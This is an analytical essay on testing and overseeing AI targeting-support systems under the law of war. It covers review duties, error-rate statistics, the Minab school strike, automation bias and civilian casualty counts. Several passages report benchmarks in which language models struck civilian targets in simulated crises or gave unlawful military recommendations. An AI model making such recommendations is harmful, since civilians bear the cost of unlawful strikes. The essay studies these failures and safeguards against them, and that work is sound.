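Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. American policy also requires legal reviews of weapons.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, but lawyers disagree about whether targeting support systems do. On the narrow reading, they do not, because software that only advises a commander injures nobody, and armies do not conduct weapons reviews of maps, binoculars or office software. The commander's decision to attack must already comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A very broad duty could also leave the few lawyers who do this work with thousands of ordinary programs to examine.

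On the broad reading, "means or method" covers more than the weapon itself. An army that lets software choose which 100 names its analysts see each day has changed how it fights, even if it drops the same bombs. Article 36 is meant to catch unlawful ways of fighting before anyone uses them, and a review limited to the bomb would miss a faulty list. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) treats the scope of Article 36 as a separate legal question for targeting AI and discusses the need for repeated reviews, since software may change after approval.

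The broad reading is better for innocent people if it covers only software that helps identify or rank targets or forecast harm. The CSIS proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon system would settle the question for the United States. Even under the narrow reading, a commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, and it is hard to see how relying on an untested tool could meet that duty.

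Lawyers reviewing a system need test results for its intended use, because a user manual cannot show them whether the software mistakes ambulance drivers for fighters. Their approval should be limited to that use. Article 36 does not cover police software, so a system shared by soldiers and police needs a separate review under human rights law.

### How many cases a proof takes

Suppose the system's true error rate is *q*. The chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any error rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out, called the 95% upper bound, is the solution of

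(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q*. The bound is therefore approximately

*q* = 3/*n*.

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test has not shown that. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need more cases to support the same claim:

| Claim to support | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
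|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 20 | 60 | 95 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Fewer than 1 in 21,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |

The last row is roughly the false positive rate that a list with 95% precision would require in the city of 2,000,000 people.

The arithmetic works only if the cases are independent. If a face matcher correctly handles 3,000 photographs of the same 30 men, the test is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate for 30 cases is about 10%.

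Developers must not keep submitting versions until one passes. Suppose they submit 20 versions of the software, each with an error rate that gives it a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. An independent tester should therefore keep the test cases secret and decide in advance how many to use.

Testing more cases also does not correct mistakes in the answer key. If the Israeli officers who checked Lavender had examined 300 names and found 30 mistakes, they would have measured an error rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as about 13%. On a list of 37,000 people, that is a difference of more than 1,000. Checking more names would have reduced this uncertainty. But if the officers counted civil defence workers as militants, even a perfect score on 37,000 names would not have shown that the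 list contained only lawful targets.

### Why known cases are scarce

To show that its software has a low average false positive rate, an agency could run it on 63,000 randomly chosen residents and investigate only the few it flags. At a base rate of 0.1%, nearly all of the residents will be innocent. However, the agency would have to search the data of tens of thousands of people whom nobody suspects.

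A low average error rate is weak evidence that the system is accurate for innocent people who resemble terrorists, and there may be too few of them to measure their error rate precisely. If the city had 50 journalists who interview militants, and the agency tested the system on all of them and found no errors, it still could not rule out an error rate of nearly 6% for similar journalists elsewhere.

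Confirmed terrorists are much scarcer. With only seven known couriers to test on, SKYNET's true recall could have been as low as 65% even if it had found all of them. Trials, confessions and captured membership records can confirm more cases, but trials take years and many intelligence files never lead to a clear answer. A strike may also destroy the phones and documents that would have shown who the person was.

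An agency that could establish the truth in 200 suitable cases a year would need 15 years to collect 3,000. By then the group would have new members and habits, and the agency would have replaced the software.

Engineers can produce thousands of simulated cases in a day, and these can reveal faults, such as software that flags every simulated taxi driver. But the simulations cannot establish an error rate for real people, because the engineers decide in advance how a simulated terrorist behaves.

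A shadow trial produces better evidence. The software runs on current data while analysts work without seeing its output, and the agency later compares the software's flags with what the analysts learned. Nobody suffers because of a mistaken flag. However, the trial delays full use of the software, and a terrorist whom the software correctly flagged during the trial might carry out an attack that the agency could have prevented. An agency can reduce this risk by starting with uses where mistakes do little harm, such as deciding which files analysts read first.

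### What a clean test can miss

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the people the system is used on resemble the test cases. This may not be true in a new place. In a neighbouring city where families share phones, for example, a call pattern that once identified a courier might come from three cousins using the same phone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites research in which image classifiers did worse on newly collected photographs, and other research showing that estimates of uncertainty can fail when conditions change. The second failure is especially dangerous in targeting, because the software may go on reporting 95% certainty after its accuracy has fallen.

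Time pressure can also change how a system performs. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Payne ran only 21 games, and they simulated nuclear crises between states rather than counter-terrorism operations. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to test a targeting system under the deadlines its users will face.

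Terrorists also try to deceive the system. The bomb-maker might leave his phone in the taxi so that his journeys appear to be the driver's. A random sample from last year, before he knew about the software, would not include this trick. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, most of them civil wars and insurgencies. Removing 40% of the information lowered the best model's score for the quality of its military decisions from 0.84 to 0.74, while replacing 40% with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. Testers should therefore include people whose job is to fool the system, though they can only try the tricks they think of.

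The system can also distort the data that engineers later use to train and test it. Suppose two districts contain 50 targets each, and the system directs 80% of the agency's surveillance to the northern one. The agency finds 40 targets in the north and 10 in the south. A system trained on these results would treat living in the north as a sign of guilt, and a test on the same records would appear to confirm this. Checking a random sample of people in both districts would expose the mistake, but analysts would have to spend time on people who had given no cause for suspicion.

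Software updates can make an old test irrelevant. Li and colleagues compressed small models, as an army might do to run them on portable computers. For one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the share of recommendations that were lawful fell from 31% to 7.5%. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory can change without any update, because what it stored last week affects what it does today. The agency can rerun old cases after each change and investigate any answers that differ, but it also needs fresh cases because the old ones become less typical. If a security fix is too urgent to wait for a full test, the agency could suspend the software's use for strikes and keep it for less harmful tasks.

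### How language models choose targets

The best-known test of whether language models select civilian targets is Toby Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, one model played six nations for 14 turns and could choose up to three actions per nation each turn. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall also calculated the average and highest expected deaths from these strikes, using a fixed casualty value for each type of target. These values were based on past attacks and ranged from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

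Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. As the crises went on, the models chose targets where more people would die, with the average casualty value of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These percentages are shares of simulations, each of which allowed up to 252 actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, about 1.4% of that maximum. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, so random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes per simulation. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably, and each such strike would have been unlawful.

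The design may have encouraged violence, since half the available actions were strikes. Drinkall had no human players for comparison and ran only 30 simulations per model, so the margins of error are wide. For Gemini-2.5, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 35%. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, and the setting was a crisis between states, so the results cannot show how a current model would treat suspects in the bomb-maker's city.

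The older GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the kind of test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o refused more than 98% of 322 requests for help in violating the law of war. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions from American military texts, and GPT-4o tied for first place with 95.4% correct. Yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The tests may have used different versions of the model, but recognising an illegal request or knowing a rule is clearly easier than following the rule through a long crisis.

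One ARMOR question is about an attack expected to cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without determining whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values, and they warn that their test does not cover deception. The US Army War College (2026) also tested knowledge when it gave four commercial models its oral examination, and none failed.

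WARBENCH measures conduct more directly, using models from early 2026. In situations where the law imposed a limit, Claude Opus 4.6 made lawful recommendations 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Even the best model therefore made an unlawful recommendation about one time in 12. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, followed by attacks on protected sites. Letting Claude reason before it answered raised its figure to 94.5%, so asking a model to list the legal limits before it recommends anything is a simple safeguard.

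Small differences between these scores mean little. Three of the tested models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, also graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers. In a check on 27 scenarios, each grader disagreed with human experts in 7% to 15% of cases. Refusal rates are also a poor guide to whether a model's recommendations are lawful, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude but made more unlawful recommendations when it answered.

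Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that models often marked civilians as targets in drone images, but it did not assess accuracy or compliance with the law of war. The November test compared 14 systems, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026).

### Who should prove what

In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article on the legal blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove that a targeting support system can operate within the law of war before they use it. They want the whole arrangement tested, including the data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. Independent auditors would check the software and how people use it, and companies would have to disclose enough for states to judge it.

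Shoker and Dorsey say that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model do not cover the law of war or military decision support. They also criticise a Pentagon report that, in an Army exercise, an AI assistant and a map layer showing civilian surroundings cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and faster checks are not necessarily more accurate.

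Developers' publications do not fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had issued fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes new tests of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and help to develop weapons. These tests measure how useful a model would be to someone misusing it. A model that is very good at locating people may still locate the wrong ones, and the risk to innocent people from an approved military user needs a different test. A later section discusses the limits companies place on such users.

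Shoker and Dorsey's proposal sets out principles without a test protocol, so someone still has to choose the test cases and the pass mark. A strict pass mark could keep every system out of use, including one that would spare civilians. Supporters of AI targeting can also fairly object that human analysts have never had to prove an error rate of one in 1,000, so analysts should be tested on the same cases with and without the software. But a lower error rate is not enough if the software also leads to more strikes. At one death per strike, an army that cuts its misidentification rate from 10% to 5% but goes from 100 strikes to 1,000 kills 50 people by mistake instead of ten.

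Narrow claims could make the burden of proof manageable. Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support broad claims about how an AI agent will behave, but could support narrow ones as testing improves, each with an expiry date and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, an agency might claim that fewer than one in 20 of the people it nominates from one group in one city are innocent, provided that analysts spend at least an hour on each name. To support this, it would need about 60 cases with no innocent person among them, preferably drawn from names just above the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. The claim might expire after six months, and it would not cover the same software used in another city or by analysts who spend three minutes on each name.

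## Verifying each target and being able to stop

Even when tests show that few of the people an agency nominates are likely to be innocent, an analyst cannot tell from those results whether a particular person is innocent. Someone has to check each name against current evidence and keep checking until the strike, because a suspect may lend out his phone or a family may come home early.

### Two separate questions

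Mistakes can occur at several stages of targeting, and Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify applies to all of them. An army decides which groups it may lawfully attack, how it will recognise their members and which features it will rely on. Software and an analyst then classify a particular person, and someone has to locate that person.

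Classifying a person and finding him need separate checks. A soldier in a firefight usually does both at once, because he can see who is shooting. An agency with a targeting support system may decide on Monday that a man builds bombs and look for his phone on Friday. It then has to know both that the man is a bomb-maker and that he is the person carrying the phone. If analysts are 95% certain of each, and the errors are independent, they are only about 90% certain of both. To reach 95% overall, they need about 97.5% on each.

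Careful work on one question cannot make up for carelessness on the other. Wolf imagines planners who gather strong evidence that a factory is military, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building.

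The law requires armies to do everything feasible, which is less than everything possible. On Wolf's reading, an army may weigh the lives a check would save against the military burden it would impose, such as delay, extra staff or danger to soldiers. The attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of innocent people on a list of 1,000. If the list contains 200 innocent people, the method would spare 100 of them, and an army would find it hard to justify refusing to use it. If the list contains ten, the method would spare five, and Wolf accepts that a heavy enough military burden could then make it infeasible.

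This test has the same gap as proportionality, since nobody has said how much delay is justified to save five lives. It is still useful, because an army can weigh a check's benefit against its burden only if it knows roughly how many innocent people are on its list. An army that has never measured that number therefore has no basis for calling another check too burdensome. Wolf treats measuring it as a precaution in itself.

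### Checking a name

Some evidence goes out of date much faster than the rest. A man who has built bombs for years will probably still be building them next week, but he may change his phone tomorrow. Suppose one in 100 links between a phone and its owner breaks each day, because the owner sells, lends or loses the phone. If a link was certain at the start, the probability that it still holds drops below 95% on the sixth day, and is 93% after a week and 74% after 30 days.

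Software should show when someone last observed each fact. The date of the last edit can mislead, because a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street name can make a ten-year-old observation look new.

The analyst also needs information that the software has not already used. Wolf describes two ways for a person to catch a machine's mistake. In a "human plausibility test", the analyst reviews some of the same data and asks whether the result looks right. The analyst can instead check a new feature, such as whether a photograph shows the taxi driver waiting outside the workshop with his meter running. The feature must also separate targets from innocent people, which is why checking only that Lavender's targets were male did so little good.

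Analysts should look for signs of innocence, because they may never come across them otherwise. Suppose the agency is 90% certain that each of 1,000 people is a target, and it assigns someone to look for evidence of innocent explanations, such as a taxi company's booking records. That person finds an explanation for 80% of the innocent people and, wrongly, for 5% of the targets.

| Result of the search | Targets | Innocent people | Chance that a person is a target |
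|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent explanation found | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| None found | 855 | 20 | 98% |

Before the search, the agency could not have attacked any of these people under a 95% minimum. Now it has 875 names above the minimum and 125 to drop or investigate further. Searching for evidence of innocence has helped it reach real targets as well as spare innocent people, although 45 targets escape for now and 20 innocent people are still among the 875.

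Failing to find an innocent explanation counts against a target only if an innocent person would probably have left a record of one. If the taxi company keeps no records, the search will find nothing there even if the driver is innocent. The search also works better if the person doing it did not nominate the target and will not be embarrassed to clear them.

### Alerts before a strike

People move after a commander has approved a strike, so someone has to keep watching. Drawing on an analysis of several thousand incidents of civilian harm, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, suggest four uses of AI as starting points:

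- **Arriving civilians.** Software watches the area around the target and alerts the crew when more people appear. A crew concentrating on the target may miss them.
- **Changes since the estimate.** Software compares the pictures behind the collateral damage estimate with the latest ones and points out differences, such as an extra car beside the house.
- **Swapped vehicles.** Software warns that the car analysts are following is no longer the one they started with.
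- **Protected symbols.** Software looks for signs such as a red cross or red crescent. Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

The third alert could save a stranger's life when the bomb-maker drives out alone, because two similar white cars may pass under a bridge together and analysts watching from above may follow the wrong one out. A protective symbol does not settle whether a building is protected, since the building can lose its protection and a group can misuse the symbol, but a crew that has missed the symbol needs to be told about it.

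Lewis and Ilachinski also conclude that such tools might have helped before the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force inspector general, who reviewed the strike, said the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but that only someone looking for a child was likely to notice. Software is well suited to spotting such details because it can scan the edges of the picture while the crew watches the target.

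These proposals identify promising uses but don't measure how well they would work. An invented example shows what an agency would need to measure. Suppose civilians arrive unexpectedly before 50 of 1,000 strikes. The software detects them in 40 of those cases and raises a false alarm in 95 (10%) of the other 950. Crews then receive 135 alerts, of which only about 30% are correct.

If crews pause at every alert, they avoid 40 dangerous strikes and make 95 unnecessary pauses. If one target in ten escapes during an unnecessary pause, about ten real targets get away. Crews who grow tired of false alarms and ignore half the alerts will avoid only 20 dangerous strikes. Civilians have also arrived before ten of the 865 strikes that trigger no alert, so someone still has to watch the video.

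### Authority to cancel

An alert protects people only if the person who sees it can stop the strike. If a warning has to go from an analyst to an intelligence officer, then to the commander, then to the crew, and each step takes 20 seconds, it will come too late for a child who appears in the last minute before the strike.

A safer rule lets anyone involved stop a strike at once, but allows only the commander who approved it to restart it, after recording what has changed. Approval should also lapse unless the commander confirms it shortly before the attack, so that a missed message delays the strike instead of letting it kill someone by mistake. An autonomous weapon should likewise stop attacking if it loses contact with its operators. However, this means an enemy can also stop the weapon by jamming the signal.

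People also need to feel able to use their authority to stop a strike. An analyst who cancels a strike on the real bomb-maker will probably hear about it, especially if the bomb-maker kills someone the following week, while one who lets a mistaken strike go ahead may never find out. The agency can reduce this imbalance by protecting anyone who stops a strike in good faith and by practising stops. For example, instructors can simulate a family arriving at the house and time how long the crew takes to stop.

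### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent failure to verify a target happened in a war between states, and the target was a building. Counter-terrorism agencies can still learn from it because they keep the same kind of records about safe houses and workshops.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. According to Airwars (2026), the school had just announced it was closing because of the war, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children. A teacher who survived said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first, and a Red Crescent doctor said it hit the area where staff had taken pupils to shelter.

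Counts of the dead differ slightly:

| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian figure reported at first | 168 | Not stated |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| United Nations mission, September 2026 | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total includes an unborn child. Iran had a political reason to report a high number, so its reduction from 168 to 156 makes the lower figure more credible. Airwars has identified by name all 157 people in its minimum count.

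### What officials have found about Minab

The United States has said little officially. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. In late September the military had still not acknowledged responsibility or published its investigation. An unnamed American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

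In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission went much further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The attacks included the one on the school, which the mission described as clearly identifiable. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators considered the American forces reckless. Recklessness matters because an honest mistake about a target is not generally a war crime. The mission's members are independent experts, not judges, and a criminal conviction would require stronger proof than reasonable grounds.

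A state can also break its duty to verify without anyone committing a crime. Amnesty International (2026) argued in March that relying on such outdated intelligence would be a serious violation of that duty.

### What the press has reported about Minab

Most of what the public knows about how the mistake happened comes from journalists' unnamed sources. In March an American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun.

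People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the school building as military in the data that Central Command received. Satellite images showed that a fence went up between the building and the neighbouring military base between 2013 and 2016, so the label was about ten years out of date. The watchtowers had gone, and the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt.

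*Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that one analyst had noticed the change. According to Bloomberg's sources, the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Planners used the main database, and the correction never reached it.

American planners also used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence automatically. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. Palantir may be right on both points, but if the staff were relying on Maven to check the intelligence and Palantir was leaving that to the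 staff, nobody was checking it. The command's civilian-protection team, which cuts had reduced to one person, did not review the site either.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the previous account, but they could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different system from Maven, or if only some of the staff saw them.

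The two accounts call for different remedies. If the staff received no warning, an alert would have helped. If officials ignored the warnings they had, another would have done little good, and the software should block a building from the strike list until someone has verified it again. Blocking is the safer choice in either case. It would delay some attacks on real military sites, but a recent satellite picture would usually be enough to lift the block.

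Speed does not fully explain the failure. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 460 a day, and 29 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent half an hour checking each one. Twenty-nine is a small number for an armed force that can strike so many targets. The school had also been in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked it long before the war began.

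### Changes after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing.

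These changes address the right problem but don't fully solve it. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets and cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. A warning might therefore lead one planner to drop a school from a target list, but the false label would still be in the database when the next planner used it. Nobody outside the military can tell how often the new warnings are right or how often users act on them.

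Counter-terrorism agencies face a harder version of this problem because several agencies and foreign partners may each have recorded the same suspicion. If one of them clears the taxi driver, the others may go on listing him for years. The agency that clears someone should send the correction to everyone who received the name, and each recipient should have to confirm that it has changed its own records. No strike based on the old entry should go ahead until all of them have confirmed the change.

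### The van at Barisha

Analysts can have years to check the facts about a fixed building, but may have only seconds for a moving vehicle. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, died. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a van, killing two men. A third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost a hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were civilians on their way home, and other accounts describe them as farm workers. Maven, which at the time searched drone video for people and vehicles, reportedly detected the van.

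The military denied harming civilians, saying that the van had shown hostile intent and had not stopped after warning shots. But failing to stop was weak evidence, because a driver who hears explosions in the dark may well keep going, whether he is a fighter or a farm worker. The soldiers did face real danger on the ground, so they could not wait as long as an agency planning to strike a sleeping man.

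The public evidence does not show what difference Maven made. If it did detect the van, it may have worked as its designers intended, because there was a van, but the detection would not have shown who was inside or why they were there. Highlighting a vehicle on a screen during a raid may still make it look more threatening, so a careful designer would label such a detection "vehicle, occupants unknown". Maven was also used in Somalia, where Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that it reduced harm.

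### How people respond to a machine's advice

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments on automation bias support their view.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser's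 competence also affected the answers. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers worse, by giving them confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision closer to a strike in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its mark and had to identify it as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's advice to about 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

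Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had received training in AI. Those whose advice was free of errors scored 85%, while those who received errors in half the cases scored 73%.

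Rejecting a name the AI suggests should take an analyst no more work than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A targeting system that lets an analyst approve a name with one click but requires a written report to reject it would create the same incentive to accept wrong suggestions.

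None of these people were intelligence officers working on a real target list, so the percentages cannot be applied to that work. Officers know their subject better than volunteers do, but they may be tired, short of time and under pressure to produce targets.

A common remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This may help, but Holbrook's participants had already given their own answers and still abandoned most of them when the robot disagreed. A stronger rule would bar reviewers from changing a "no" to a "yes" after seeing the machine's score. The disagreement would go to a second analyst, who would examine the evidence without seeing the score or the first analyst's answer. This would require a second review for every disputed name, and some real targets would escape in the meantime.

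### The reviewer's load

Good rules fail if reviewers have no time to follow them. Reviewing 200 nominations for 30 minutes each takes 100 hours, which would occupy 20 officers for a day if each could do five hours of close work. A single officer could review all 200 in 67 minutes by spending 20 seconds on each, which is about the time one officer said he gave each of Lavender's names.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people nominated as targets are innocent, and hurried reviewers catch 30 of these mistakes while wrongly rejecting 45 real targets. They approve 925 people, 70 of whom are innocent. The agency can truthfully say that a human approved every target, but the review has lowered the share of innocent people only from 10% to 7.6%.

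The next table keeps the number of wrongly rejected targets at 45 and changes only how many mistakes the reviewers catch:

| Mistakes caught, out of 100 | Names approved | Innocent people among them | Share of approved names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| 55 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 80 | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 92 | 863 | 8 | 0.9% |

Reviewers would have to catch more than half of the mistakes just to bring the list to 95% precision. The third row matches the search for innocent explanations described earlier, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

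An agency with a fixed staff therefore has to limit the number of nominations. Four officers with five hours each can give 30 minutes to 40 names. If the software produces 200, they could spend six minutes on each or review only the 40 with the strongest evidence. Reviewing only the 40 is better for strikes, and the agency can keep the other 160 people under surveillance until someone has time to review them. The agency will reach fewer real targets that day, and one of those still waiting for review may carry out an attack. To reach more of them without shortening the reviews, the agency has to hire more reviewers.

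Better software makes fewer mistakes, which can make each one harder for a reviewer to catch, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff do with luggage. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

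If reviewers of target lists behaved the same way, cutting the share of wrong nominations from 10% to 1% would reduce the mistakes they missed from 16 to 3 per 1,000 nominations. That would still be well worth doing, but it is roughly a fivefold improvement, and an agency that expected a tenfold one would underestimate how many innocent people remained on its list.

Airports deal with this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see. An agency could do the same with fake nominations of people it knows to be innocent, as long as separate software prevents anyone from acting on them. Mistakes would be less rare, so reviewers would have more reason to look for them, and the agency could measure how many they catch. If a team caught 30 of 100 planted mistakes, its true catch rate would probably be between about 22% and 40%. A supervisor who had assumed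 80% would know to stop sending that team's approvals to commanders until the team had fewer names to review or more time for each.

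## Measuring the effect on civilians and on terrorism

An agency can use fake nominations to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, but to learn how many innocent people its strikes kill, someone has to count the dead and find out who they were. Armed forces and outside monitors both try to do this, and their results differ widely in Somalia, where the United States has carried out strikes since 2007, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab.

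### Two counts of the same dead

By December 2025 the American military had confirmed killing five civilians in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the number between 91 and 167, so even its minimum is 18 times as high. Airwars collects local news, social media posts, photographs and official statements about each strike, then grades the evidence that civilians died:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents | Reported civilian deaths |
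|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | The US accepts responsibility, or two or more credible sources report the harm and US forces probably struck nearby | 37 | 91–167 |
| Weak | A single source | 25 | 89–98 |
| Contested | Competing claims about who was responsible | 23 | 53–122 |
| Discounted | The dead were fighters, or someone else was probably responsible | 14 | 11–20 |

The estimate uses only the first row. Including the weak reports would nearly double the minimum, so the total depends heavily on how much evidence the monitor requires.

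Outside monitors can count too few civilian deaths or too many. Al-Shabaab bans civilians in its territory from having smartphones, so there may be no photograph or social media post of a death in a remote village. A family may also describe a dead fighter as a farmer. Monitors may blame the wrong country for a strike, because the CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes, and other foreign forces, including Turkey's, now work with the Somali government.

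The US military knows exactly when and where it struck and has video that outsiders lack, but it has seldom interviewed civilian witnesses. Between 2016 and 2019, US Africa Command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya without interviewing any, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. A spokesman said the command could not reach areas held by al-Shabaab and had other ways to assess the reports. Researchers who examined 228 US investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria found that investigators had visited the site in 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%.

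Amnesty International showed that interviews in Somalia were difficult but possible. Its researchers invited witnesses to travel to Mogadishu and spoke to them there, in person or through an encrypted app. None of the 150 people they interviewed had heard from an American or Somali official. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that Amnesty examined 15 strikes but published its findings on only five, because in the others it had too little evidence or believed that only fighters had died.

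Sometimes the two sides agree on the number of dead but disagree about who they were. In one case, Amnesty and the military both counted four deaths. The military called all four members or affiliates of al-Shabaab, while Amnesty counted one member and three civilians, including well diggers and a mobile phone company's employee. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that forces could treat any man of military age as a legitimate target if they saw him with suspected members in a place classified as supporting the group. A loose target definition therefore exposes more civilians to attack and then leaves them out of the count of civilian deaths.

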